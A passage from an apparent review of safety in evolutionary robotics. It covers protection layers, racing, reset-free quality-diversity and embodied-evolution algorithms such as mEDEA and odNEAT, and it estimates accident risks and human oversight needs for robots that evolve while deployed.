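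Quality-diversity searches also now produce too many candidates to test them all on hardware. *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (2026) reports nearly 4,000 different working robot designs from a single run. Building and testing them all would take more than five months of round-the-clock work, even at one hour per design. A laboratory has to evaluate almost all of them only in simulation, and use those results to decide which few are safe enough to build.

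## Stopping a trial before it does damage

A controller can pass every simulated test and still drive the real robot towards a staircase that the simulator left out. While the controller is running, a guard can interrupt the trial before an accident happens or make the accident less severe. Guards work with controllers of any size because they respond to what the robot is doing rather than to the controller's genome.

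### Padding, tethers and limits

The simplest guards are physical. A robot that hits a wall at 1 metre per second and stops within a millimetre decelerates at about 500 m/s², or 50 times gravity. Stopping over two centimetres of foam reduces this to about 25 m/s². A tether from an overhead frame can catch a walking robot before it reaches the floor. But the tether may also steady the robot or carry some of its weight, which makes the controller score better than it would untethered.

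Software can also cap the robot's speed, torque or acceleration. Wahby and Hamann (2015), in *On the Tradeoff Between Hardware Protection and Optimization Success*, warn that limiting acceleration makes collisions milder but also excludes potentially efficient solutions. Suppose a robot starts from rest half a metre from a wall. If it accelerates at 1 m/s², it hits the wall after one second at 1 m/s. A cap of 0.25 m/s² halves the impact speed and cuts the energy to a quarter, but no controller can cover the half metre in less than two seconds.

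For a robot that has to balance, a limit on the motors can itself cause a fall. In the pole model of a two-legged robot, gravity accelerates a robot leaning by θ radians at 9.8θ rad/s², and the controller has to produce more than that in the opposite direction. If the motors can supply at most 1 rad/s², a robot that is momentarily still can recover from a lean of up to 5.8 degrees. Halving the limit to spare the motors also halves that angle.

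### A layer between the controller and the motors

A hardware protection layer is more selective. It is a program that sits between the evolved controller and the motors and checks each command against the sensor readings, possibly with the help of a model of the surroundings. If it classifies a command as too risky, it stops the robot. Wahby and Hamann describe this layer, citing the 2010 book *Symbiotic Multi-Robot Organisms*, edited by Levi and Kernbach. They did not build it, and they left a comparison with other kinds of protection to future work.

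Their main doubt is whether a simple robot's sensors are good enough. Their robot was a small Lego car with one ultrasonic distance sensor on each side. Reading all four sensors took 0.06 seconds, and at 20 centimetres per second the car moved 1.2 centimetres in that time. The sensors also tended to overestimate the distance to a smooth wall that the car was approaching at a shallow angle, so a protection layer could miss the wall.

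Even with perfect readings, the layer has to act early enough for the robot to stop:

trigger distance = vτ + v²/(2b)

Here v is the robot's speed, τ is the delay before it reacts and b is how hard it brakes. If the Lego car braked at 1 m/s², the layer would have to act 3.2 centimetres from a wall. At 0.25 m/s², the distance would be 9.2 centimetres. The car's task was parallel parking, and the shorter of its two parking slots left only about 7.5 centimetres free at each end. Its motor had a single speed in each direction, so it could not slow down to park. With the weaker brakes, a layer that prevented every collision would keep the car from parking.

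Stopping the motors is safe for a wheeled robot on a level floor, but a drone would drop and a two-legged robot would topple. Lehman mentions the option of handing control to a policy known to be safe when the robot meets unfamiliar circumstances. The handover still has to come in time. In the pole model with the limit of 1 rad/s², a backup controller can save a robot that leans 3 degrees and is tipping further at 8 degrees per second, but not one tipping at 10 degrees per second from the same angle. A layer that checked only the angle would treat both cases alike.

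### Racing

Another way to cut a trial short is to abandon controllers that are doing badly. Haasdijk, Atta-ul-Qayyum and Eiben introduced this technique, called racing, to on-board evolution in 2011. In their algorithm, a robot stores a small population of controllers and tests new ones in turn. A trial continues only as long as

F(t) ≥ F_worst − 2ξ(t), with ξ(t) = √( (F_best − F_worst)² ln(2/α) / (βt) )

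F(t) is the new controller's average fitness per time step after t steps, and F_best and F_worst are the best and worst scores in the stored population. The significance level α and the setting β determine how strict the test is. The allowance 2ξ(t) shrinks as the trial goes on, so a trial can continue after a poor start but ends if the scores stay poor.

Suppose the best stored controller scores 10, the worst scores 4, α is 0.05 and β is 2. The allowance is then about 16.3/√t. A new controller that averages 2 is abandoned at step 67, and one that averages 3 is abandoned at step 266. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its basic form assumes independent measurements. But a robot's scores at successive moments are usually related, so α is only a rough guide to how often racing rejects a good controller by mistake.

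Racing significantly improved performance on every task that Haasdijk and co-workers tried, whichever settings they used in the formula. They had developed the underlying algorithm on simulated e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies* had earlier applied similar bounds to evolution strategies. Its method stops sampling a controller's performance once the controller is clearly promising or clearly not, which avoids repeated trials of bad controllers. Silva later developed a racing method for groups of robots in a thesis that ends with tests on real robots, which evolved solutions to three classic tasks in an hour or less. This result validates the research as a whole rather than racing in particular.

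All this work was meant to save time, so any gain in safety is indirect. Racing shortens trials in which a controller scores badly while straining the robot, for example by pressing it against a wall. But the rule uses the average score so far, which may give no warning of a crash. The wheeled robot with a₃ = 0 gets the maximum score for distance until it hits the wall on its right. A controller that keeps the robot still is harmless, but it scores badly from the start, so racing soon ends its trial.

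The robot also uses the time saved to test more controllers. Suppose bad controllers make a robot fall within the first second, and racing halves the average length of a trial. The robot then tests twice as many controllers per hour and falls about twice as often. The whole search would involve fewer falls only if it also needed to test fewer controllers, which faster trials do not guarantee.

### Returning to a safe area

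An interrupted trial may leave the robot somewhere dangerous for the next controller. In the parking experiments, a person put the car back at the start each time. Hand-coded routines repositioned the physical AIBO robots.

In *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022) let a six-legged robot return to safety using gaits it had already learned. Their program learns a model of how the robot moves, and it evolves new gaits inside that model. Before each trial, it predicts where every candidate gait would take the robot from its current position. It discards those predicted to end outside a safe area and runs the most useful of the rest, for example the one least like any gait already tested. If the robot leaves the safe area anyway, the program stops testing new gaits and runs whichever tested gait should bring the robot furthest back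 towards safety.

Lim and colleagues compared this with two methods that ignored the boundary. The safe area was a circle with a radius of two metres, and the robot had to be reset when it went more than 50 centimetres outside it. Each run had 10,000 trials, and the table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | Trials that ended outside the safe area | Manual resets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quality-diversity | 908 | 54 |
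| The same with a learned model | 1,040 | 114 |
| Reset-free method | 1 | 0 |

The safer method also found slightly more varied gaits than the other method with a learned model. In the strictest version of the rule, a gait must take the robot roughly towards the centre, within an angle that depends on the robot's position. Lim and colleagues say this limit is tightest near the boundary, but under their printed formula it is tightest midway, at about 76 degrees from the direct route, and loosens to 90 degrees at the boundary.

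The method needs a variety of gaits, since a robot that could only walk forwards might have no way to get back. When Lim and colleagues evolved candidates towards a narrower goal, the robot found fewer kinds of gait and needed more recovery steps. Diversity was a disadvantage in Allmendinger and Knowles's model of irreplaceable robots, but the diverse offspring in that model were untested, whereas the recovery gaits have already had a trial.

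All the learning took place in simulation. Lim and colleagues demonstrated the movement on a real robot but left learning on one to future work. The program also had to know the layout of the safe area, and the first gaits were random because there was no model yet to check them with. The check covers only where a gait ends, so a gait could pass through an obstacle on the way. Even so, in a simulated room with up to 15 columns, the method learned about as well as a version that was reset after every collision. "Safe" here means away from obstacles, so a fall in the middle of the safe area would not count against a gait.

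### How selection responds to a guard

A guard also changes the fitness scores that selection uses. Suppose a protection layer turns the wheeled robot away from every wall on its right, and the fitness function ignores these overrides. The weight a₃, which used to make the robot turn away from these walls, no longer affects fitness, so selection doesn't remove harmful changes to it. If each generation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, then after 64 generations a₃ will have drifted from −0.8 to 0 or above in about 16 per cent of lineages. Those robots will drive safely until someone removes the layer or its sensor fails.

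Selection could also favour controllers that rely on the layer. A robot that speeds towards walls and leaves the steering to the layer may cover more ground than one that slows down in time. This may be acceptable if the layer is permanent, but then every controller depends on a single program and its sensors.

Penalising each override should have the opposite effect, because controllers that rarely trigger the layer would leave more offspring. Both predictions are inferences from how selection works. Wahby and Hamann tested a related idea in simulation, a fitness penalty for collisions. They tried eight penalties from 0 to 3, with 50 runs of 1,800 trials for each. Collisions fell steadily as the penalty rose to 1, and the best controllers remained good. Larger penalties lowered the fitness of the best controllers, perhaps partly because some of them still touched a wall and were penalised.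 Even with a penalty of 1, there were still more than 400 collisions per run, in over a fifth of trials.

They then evolved controllers on the Lego car itself, with ten runs for each of three parking tasks:

| Task | Trials per run | Average collisions per run | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long slot | 150 | 81 | 54% |
| Short slot | 150 | 88 | 59% |
| Short slot, entered forwards | 300 | 144 | 48% |

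After each collision, the program switched off the motor. This kept the car from pushing against the wall but did not prevent the impact. Wahby and Hamann consider the collision rate good for a method that works only through the fitness function, given that each run started with random controllers. The car evidently remained usable, or at least repairable, through about 3,100 collisions, but a heavier or faster robot might not.

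Their scoring also shows how ending a trial can distort selection. The car lost 0.2 points for every time step it stood still but, in the first two tasks, only 0.4 points for a collision. A collision also ended the trial, so the car could lose no more points for standing still. Pausing for three steps (0.18 seconds) therefore lost the car more points than hitting a wall, although its final position also affected the score. An early stop can benefit a dangerous controller if the fitness function adds up penalties over time. If the function adds up rewards, such as metres driven, a stopped controller loses whatever it would have gained in the rest of the trial.

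### Whether a person has to be involved

All these guards depend on human knowledge, since someone chose the torque limit, mapped the safe area or defined a risky command. This fits Lehman's suspicion that safe exploration may be impossible without human oversight, because the robot needs an accurate world model, labelled examples of danger or an overseer.

Methods that start from safe seeds seem to avoid all three. In the drone experiment, SafeOpt determined which controllers were safe to run, but people had supplied the stable first controller, the safety score and its threshold. For LoSBO, they would also have to supply the limits L and E. These methods therefore still need human knowledge, but before the first trial instead of during it.

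They do show that a robot doesn't need labelled examples of every danger. With a safe controller and a valid limit on how fast safety changes, it can rule out controllers that would fail in ways nobody has thought of, as long as the failure would show up in the safety score.

A robot could also learn without human help by having accidents. Lehman describes genomes that tolerate mutation and the instincts of curiosity and fear as nature's "hard-won solution" to safe exploration. Evolution produced them without an overseer, but a great many organisms died in the process. A laboratory with a hundred cheap robots might likewise accept a few losses so that the robots can learn without human help. If its safety budget is zero, it can't accept any, and Lehman's argument that the knowledge has to come from people then seems right, even if nobody watches the trials.

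Lehman notes that human feedback is expensive, so the practical problem is using it efficiently. He proposes borrowing from reinforcement learning, where Saunders and co-workers used human oversight in 2018 to train a model that blocks unsafe actions. He also mentions a 2016 method by Lipton and co-workers that stores catastrophic actions and rehearses them so that the learner avoids them. That method needs some catastrophes to learn from, so a model that blocks unsafe actions looks more suitable for a robot that must avoid catastrophes entirely.

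Such a blocker would be a protection layer that learns from examples what counts as dangerous. It could make Safety-Oriented Search and violation avoidance more useful on hardware, because both need records of unsafe behaviour. The program would gain one without an accident each time a person or a blocker stopped a dangerous command.

A learned blocker would be hard to keep reliable during evolution, because if people trained it on one generation's mistakes, it would have to screen later mutants that behave differently. If it missed 1 per cent of dangerous commands, about ten in every 1,000 would cause accidents. Misses might also become more common, because a controller that scores well through a risky move the blocker doesn't detect will leave more offspring than one the blocker keeps stopping. Selection would then exploit gaps in the blocker much as it exploits quirks in a simulator, and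 people would have to keep adding training examples as the controllers evolved.

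## How robots that evolve while they work contain the risk

In embodied evolution, each robot in a group changes its own controller while it works, usually with nobody there to see and correct its mistakes. No central computer checks the new controller. Most of the protection comes from having many robots. They share the trials, the others keep working when one fails, and a controller that disables its robot has fewer chances to spread.

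### The control loop

The 2018 review by Bredeche and colleagues describes the program that every robot runs. It repeats the following steps for as long as the robot operates:

1. The active controller reads the sensors and drives the motors.
2. The robot calculates its own score, for example from its speed, its collisions or the objects it has collected.
3. If another robot is nearby, the two exchange genomes, and each stores the one it receives.
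4. At some point the robot replaces its controller. It picks parents from the stored genomes, mutates or combines them, and hands control to the offspring.

The fourth step can start when a timer runs out, when a promising genome arrives, or when the robot's virtual energy falls. Virtual energy is a running score that drops unless the robot does well. In each case, an untested offspring takes over a working robot. It starts wherever the previous controller left off, because nobody moves the robots back to a starting position. If the wheeled robot has a wall close on its right when the offspring with a₃ = 0 takes over, it hits the wall, which its parent would have avoided.

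Several of the methods already described could be added to this loop, although it doesn't require any of them. Safe mutation could limit how far the offspring differs from its parents, screening could reject the offspring before the handover, and a protection layer could check its commands afterwards.

### Eight robots and a lamp

Watson and colleagues built eight robots, each 12 centimetres across, from plastic food containers and Lego motors. The robots drove around a pen of 130 by 200 centimetres, drew power from the floor and had to reach a lamp in the middle. Each controller had four whole-number weights from −8 to 7, so there were 65,536 possible controllers.

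Every robot kept a virtual energy level between 10 and 255. Reaching the lamp added 127, and each broadcast subtracted 1. On each pass through its program, a robot broadcast one of its weights with a probability of about energy/255, after changing it at random by −1, 0 or 1. A robot within about four centimetres copied the weight over its own with a probability of about 1 − energy/255, based on the receiver's energy. A robot with an energy of 200 therefore broadcast on about 78 per cent of passes and accepted about 22 per cent of the weights it received.

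In six 140-minute runs, the group was reaching the lamp about four times a minute after the first 20 minutes. It eventually did better than a hand-tuned controller, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Parts of this design were cautious. All weights started at zero, so the robots stood still until mutation changed the weights. Whatever the evolved network did, a hand-coded routine turned any robot whose sensor readings had stopped changing, assuming it was stuck. Mutation changed a weight by at most 1, but the weight a robot copied could be very different from its own, so its behaviour could still change a lot.

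A robot also kept its energy level when it accepted a new weight. Watson and colleagues reasoned that an offspring resembles its parent, so the old level is a useful first estimate of how well the new controller performs. But if the new weight ruins the controller, the robot still has the energy that the old one earned. For example, if a robot with an energy of 200 accepts a harmful weight and never reaches the lamp again, it will make 100 broadcasts by the time its energy falls to 100, and about 25 of them will contain the harmful weight or a close variant. Meanwhile, its high energy makes it reject most of the weights that might repair it.

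### One champion and one challenger

Bredeche, Haasdijk and Eiben proposed (1+1)-online evolution in 2009 for a robot that evolves alone. Montanier and Bredeche (2011) explain and extend the algorithm in *Embedded Evolutionary Robotics*. Evolution on a single robot is not embodied evolution in the narrow sense, but Montanier and Bredeche suggest running a copy of the algorithm on each robot in a group and letting the robots exchange their best genomes.

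The robot stores its best controller so far, called the champion, and tests mutated copies of it, called challengers. A challenger that scores higher becomes the new champion. Because the robot starts each trial in a different place, a poor controller can score well by luck. The algorithm therefore uses about one trial in five to re-evaluate the champion, and the new score replaces the old one. In one simulated run, a challenger became champion at trial 126, scored badly when retested at trial 132, and soon lost its place.

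Re-evaluation also makes the search a little safer, since a fifth of the trials use a controller that has already worked at least once. But it is a weak test for rare accidents. A champion that crashes in one trial in ten has about a 48 per cent chance of completing seven re-evaluations without crashing.

Each trial begins with an unscored recovery period, so that a good controller is not at a disadvantage if its predecessor left the robot facing a wall. This makes the scoring fairer but does not protect the robot, because the new controller is already driving and a collision during recovery does not lower its score. In a test on a real robot, recovery and scoring each lasted seven seconds, so half of each trial did not count towards selection.

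The algorithm also makes larger, riskier mutations when it stops making progress. The standard deviation of the noise added to each weight starts at 0.01 after a new champion appears and doubles with every challenger that fails, up to a maximum of 4. The weights range only from −4 to 4, so at the maximum a challenger is close to a random controller. If the wheeled robot's working genome were the champion, the first challenger would behave almost exactly like it. The seventh would have an 11 per cent chance of losing its reaction to walls on the right (a₃ at zero or above), and from the tenth onwards the chance would be 42 per cent.

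A robot with a good champion tests the most heavily mutated challengers, even though it has the least to gain from them, because a good champion is hard to beat. In one simulated run, a champion kept its place from trial 180 to trial 538 and survived 64 re-evaluations. The remaining trials, nearly 300, went to challengers that lost, almost all of which would have been mutated with the maximum noise. On a real robot with 14-second trials, testing these challengers would have taken more than an hour.

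Montanier and Bredeche wanted to avoid wasting this time. Their extended version stores the champion after seven re-evaluations and starts again from a random genome. This finds more good controllers, but it replaces a proven controller on the robot with an untested one.

The extended version ran for 70 minutes, or about 300 trials, on a four-wheeled robot with seven distance sensors. The best controllers avoided walls, and nobody had to step in. The fitness function probably helped. It multiplied forward speed by how straight the robot drove and how far it stayed from obstacles, so a controller lost points for approaching a wall even without touching it.

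### Evolution without a fitness function

Bredeche and Montanier introduced the mEDEA algorithm in *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents* (2010). In mEDEA, the robots do not measure performance. Each robot broadcasts its genome to others within range while it drives. At the end of a generation, it deletes its own genome, picks one at random from those it has received, mutates it and starts again. A robot that has received none stands still until another robot passes.

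A genome spreads if its robot meets many others, and a robot that is stuck or out of power meets few. Bredeche and Montanier call robots the genomes' "vehicles" and note that a successful genome has to limit the risk to its vehicle and also make it seek out other robots, two requirements that may conflict.

In one experiment, 100 simulated robots ran the algorithm for 150 generations. Halfway through, the robots suddenly needed to collect food to keep moving. The number of active robots fell sharply and then recovered in most runs, but in three runs out of 100 every robot ended up without a genome.

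Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues later ran mEDEA on up to 20 real e-pucks in a 280 by 230 centimetre arena, as reported in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*. After 21 preliminary experiments, they ran eight main ones of 30 to 45 minutes each, with generations of about 70 seconds. The robots received the direction and distance of an object called the sun, which gave them no benefit. In many cases most of the group still came to drive towards it, because a robot that goes where the others go has more chances to spread its genome.

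In the run the researchers describe in detail, between 14 and 18 of the 19 robots were active at first. The number dropped to eight as the group lost its shared habit of heading for the sun, and later rose to 19. To keep the group from dying out, the researchers had added a rule that any robot idle for five generations would restart with a random genome. This kept the experiment going but also put more random controllers on the hardware.

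The robots could hardly have learned to avoid collisions. Their infrared sensors detected obstacles only within a centimetre, and the controllers issued five commands a second. An e-puck at its top speed of about 12.6 centimetres per second travels 2.5 centimetres between commands, so it could hit an obstacle before the controller reacted.

### Waiting for a controller to fail

Silva and co-workers introduced odNEAT in 2012. It evolves both the structure and the weights of each robot's neural network. Each robot keeps a small population of genomes, including some received from other robots. The active controller has a virtual energy level that rises and falls with its performance, and the robot replaces the controller only when this energy runs out.

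A new controller gets a protected first period during which the robot will not replace it, however badly it performs. This gives it a fair chance if it starts in a bad position. It also has the opposite effect on the hardware to racing, which cuts bad trials short, because a controller that presses the robot against a wall keeps doing so until the period ends.

Each robot also keeps a list of genomes that have recently failed and ignores similar ones from other robots. This resembles violation avoidance and has the same weakness, since a genome gets on the list only after a failure. A failure usually means poor performance, so the list would not contain the fast walker with the overheating motor. The list also filters only genomes from other robots, so a robot could still produce a similar mutant itself.

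Silva and co-workers developed odNEAT in simulation, on tasks such as gathering in a group, avoiding obstacles and driving to a light. In Silva's later tests on real robots, evolution also worked when it started from controllers evolved in simulation rather than random ones.

### How often an untested controller takes over

The four algorithms put new controllers on the robots at very different rates:

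| Algorithm | Usual starting controllers | When a changed controller takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | All weights zero | When the robot accepts a weight from another robot |
| (1+1)-online | Random | In about four trials out of five |
| mEDEA | Random | Every generation, or about every 70 seconds on the e-pucks |
| odNEAT | Random | When the current controller runs out of energy |

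The difference matters most after the robots have learned their task. odNEAT keeps a controller that does well, so changes become rare, whereas mEDEA drops even an excellent controller after one generation and only mutated copies of it continue. A group of 19 active e-pucks switches to nearly 1,000 new controllers an hour. If one in 1,000 were damaging, the group would have about one accident an hour for as long as it worked.

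Embodied evolution is meant to continue after deployment, so unlike a laboratory run, it has no upper limit on the number of trials. Unless the share of damaging offspring falls to zero or the robots eventually stop producing offspring, they will exceed any fixed limit on total damage. This problem is more basic than the size of any one mutation.

### Sharing the trials among many robots

Watson and colleagues point out that eight robots each need only an eighth of the running time that one robot would. In an example they take from Mataric and Cliff, who admitted that it was exaggerated, evolution takes about five years with one robot and 18 days with 100. Bredeche and colleagues add in their review that each robot spends less time running poor controllers and so wears less.

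This helps with wear. A motor that would fail after a year of driving could not finish the five-year experiment, but it would easily last 18 days.

Sharing the trials among more robots has no such benefit for sudden accidents. The example involves about ten million 15-second trials, however many robots share them. If one trial in a million wrecks a robot or injures someone, there will be about ten such accidents, and the group of 100 robots will have them all within 18 days.

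Spreading the trials across a group of robots would reduce the number of accidents only if the group needed fewer trials in total. That is possible, since the review cites work by Alba showing that the speedup from parallel evolution can exceed the number of machines. But parallel trials can also add accidents, because 20 robots may all be running offspring of the same bad parent when the first one crashes, whereas a single robot can change its search after an accident, before the next trial.

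The robots can also hit one another, so a bad controller can damage a robot whose own controller is good. Eight robots in a pen form 28 pairs that might collide, and 20 robots form 190. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that robots in a shared space interfere with one another, and mEDEA can make this worse because it rewards controllers that bring robots together.

### When some robots fail

A group has no single robot or computer whose failure ends the search, so Watson and colleagues expected performance to decline gradually as robots broke down. This protects the task rather than the individual robots, and only while enough robots remain.

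The number of robots was the most important setting in the preliminary mEDEA experiments, and nine robots gave completely different results from 20. When robots are few or their radio range is short, they meet less often, and more of them are left without a genome. A group of 20 that loses half its robots could therefore lose most of its ability to evolve, as well as half its capacity for work.

A group can also lose all its controllers while every robot is intact. In simulations of the sun experiment with between 10 and 80 robots, Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues examined one run for each combination of group size and radio range, and 20 per cent of these runs ended with no active robots. In one of them, 24 robots had converged on where to gather before a series of bad mutations around generation 120 wiped out every genome. This is harmless for e-pucks, because a robot without a genome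 stops, but drones would need some other default.

Redundancy would protect against this too if the robots kept old genomes. Each robot could, for example, store the last controller that had worked for an hour and go back to it when no other genomes arrived. However, mEDEA deletes the active genome at the end of each generation, even if the robot has nothing to replace it with.

### Selection against damage

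If a controller breaks its robot early in a generation, the robot stops meeting others, so the controller leaves fewer copies. This selects against damage without a fitness function. In the mEDEA simulations, robots that only had to meet one another evolved to avoid obstacles, although the program did not directly reward this.

On the real e-pucks, a flaw in the tracking system strengthened the effect. The system used cameras to determine which robots were close enough to communicate, but it often lost track of robots that were in a collision. Those robots could not spread their genomes until they moved apart. A designer could do the same on purpose by switching off a robot's broadcasts for a minute after each collision.

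Like a fitness penalty, this kind of selection acts only after the robot has been damaged. It also works only if the damage comes quickly and stops the genome from spreading. Suppose a controller burns out a motor after ten minutes. If a generation lasts 70 seconds, eight generations will have passed by then. If each copy of the genome leaves two copies per generation, that is enough time for 256 copies, far more than the number of robots in the group. All the robots could therefore be overheating before the first one fails. A failed robot can also keep broadcasting its genome to passing robots if its radio still works.

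Wear is even harder to select against, because a robot may run dozens of controllers in an hour, and the one running when a gear breaks may have caused little of the damage.

Risky controllers can also spread more than careful ones. If a careful controller reaches two other robots an hour and its robot lasts 100 hours, it makes 200 contacts. A risky one that reaches five an hour and destroys its robot after 50 hours makes 250. Selection favours the risky controller, although the owner loses robots twice as fast. How often robots meet, and where, therefore affects how much damage a controller can do to its robot and still spread. If the sun in the e-puck experiments had been at the top of a staircase, the robots would have gathered there despite the risk of falling.

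Researchers are still studying mating that depends on location, for example in *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution via Spatial Mating* (2026). A useful safety measurement would be the number of robots lost under each mating rule.

### Small robots and uncounted damage

The experiments on real robots used machines that could hardly hurt anything. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), which reconstructs the e-puck robot in a simulator, gives it a mass of 0.15 kilograms and a top speed of 0.126 metres per second. At that speed, it hits a wall with about as much energy as it would gain by falling 0.8 millimetres. A 50-kilogram delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has about 47,000 times as much kinetic energy. The arenas used by Watson and colleagues and in the mEDEA experiments were pens with nothing fragile in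 them.

The researchers did not report accident counts for these robots. Watson and colleagues counted arrivals at the lamp. In the mEDEA experiments, the researchers counted active robots, but an inactive robot usually lacked a genome rather than being broken. They mention in a footnote that they had removed one robot because of a technical failure in an earlier experiment, but they don't give the cause. The 29 experiments total at least 170 hours of robot time, so a single failure would be a good record, but it is unclear whether an evolved controller caused it or whether other failures went unmentioned.

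The decentralised design makes accidents harder to count. Each robot has to measure its own performance, so an e-puck that cannot sense a wall cannot reliably count its collisions with it. A broken robot may be unable to report anything. Watson and colleagues found their experiments awkward to monitor without a central computer, and they could not record which robots had exchanged weights.

They also admit that their robots, which reproduced without human help, needed almost constant care, as most research robots do. Their paper thanks two people for maintaining the robots.

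Robots in a group could learn from one another's accidents. If each robot broadcast its new genome before activating it, the others could mark that genome as suspect when the robot stopped transmitting or reported a collision. One accident might then warn 19 other robots. In odNEAT, robots already list failed genomes, but each robot keeps its own list. Even with a shared list, an accident would have to happen before a genome could be marked, and a robot that had merely driven out of radio range would cause a false alarm.

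### Supervision and user control

In their review, Bredeche and colleagues treat safety as an open problem. They warn that robots that adapt by themselves may develop in ways that do not meet people's needs or are undesirable to them, so there must be some way to control the adaptation. But they want to restrict it as little as possible, because restrictions make learning less effective.

They argue that users cannot be expected to monitor the robots closely. Close supervision may even be impossible where autonomous robots are most useful, such as in exploring an unknown environment or in search and rescue. If Lehman is also right to suspect that human oversight is needed, people have to provide it before the robots leave, for example through safe starting controllers or limits on speed and force.

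One possibility the review mentions is to build ethical rules into the robots, so that they choose actions by weighing good and bad consequences or by comparing the situation with cases on which people agree. Another is interactive evolution, in which people judge some of the behaviours and the robots learn a model of what users want. The robots could then use this model to evaluate new behaviours when nobody is watching.

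Neither an ethical rule nor a model of users' wishes would automatically prevent the accidents that mutation causes. An ethical rule inside the evolving network could itself mutate, so it would have to sit in a separate program that evolution cannot change. A model of users' wishes could screen offspring before they take control of the robot, but only if it could predict behaviour from a genome. If it could only evaluate observed behaviour, the robot would have to carry out the dangerous action first. The model would also be least reliable for new kinds of behaviour, which open-ended evolution is supposed to produce.

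### Robots that build new robots

If robots could evolve their bodies as well as their controllers, the group would no longer have a fixed size. Bredeche and colleagues note that 3D printing could allow robots to reproduce physically, which would permit "more risky behaviour as broken robots could be replaced or recycled". In the lethal model of Allmendinger and Knowles, each loss permanently reduced the number of trials. By contrast, a workshop that builds five robots a week could replace five lost robots a week indefinitely.

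This makes it acceptable to lose more robots, but not to injure more people. The group would stay the same size and might perform well while destroying 260 robots a year. If one wreck in 100 also injured a bystander, that would mean two or three injuries a year. A laboratory also has less practical reason to be careful with replaceable robots than with a single expensive machine.

When robots' bodies evolve too, checking the controller alone would miss some risks. A controller that was safe on the parent robot's body may tip over a body with longer legs, and a heavier body does more harm in a collision at the same speed. Each new robot would need a first trial of its controller and body together, and limits on speed and force might have to change with the body.

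Physical reproduction is also easier for people to stop if all new robots have to come from a single workshop. Suppose 20 robots and their copies can each build one copy a week. If none break, there will be more than 20,000 after ten weeks. If a workshop builds all the new robots instead, at one a day, there will be 90. People could inspect each robot before it left the workshop, refuse to build some designs, and end reproduction by cutting the power. The robots already at work would still need their own stop mechanism.

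Central control of this kind would rule out embodied evolution as Watson and colleagues defined it. It would also be hard to maintain far from people. Eiben and colleagues suggest that physical evolution might take place, for example, in a population of robots exploring another planet. A workshop there would have to run without people nearby, and a command to stop could take more than 20 minutes to arrive from Earth. A limit on reproduction, such as a fixed supply of motors that the robots could not make themselves, would have to be in place before launch.
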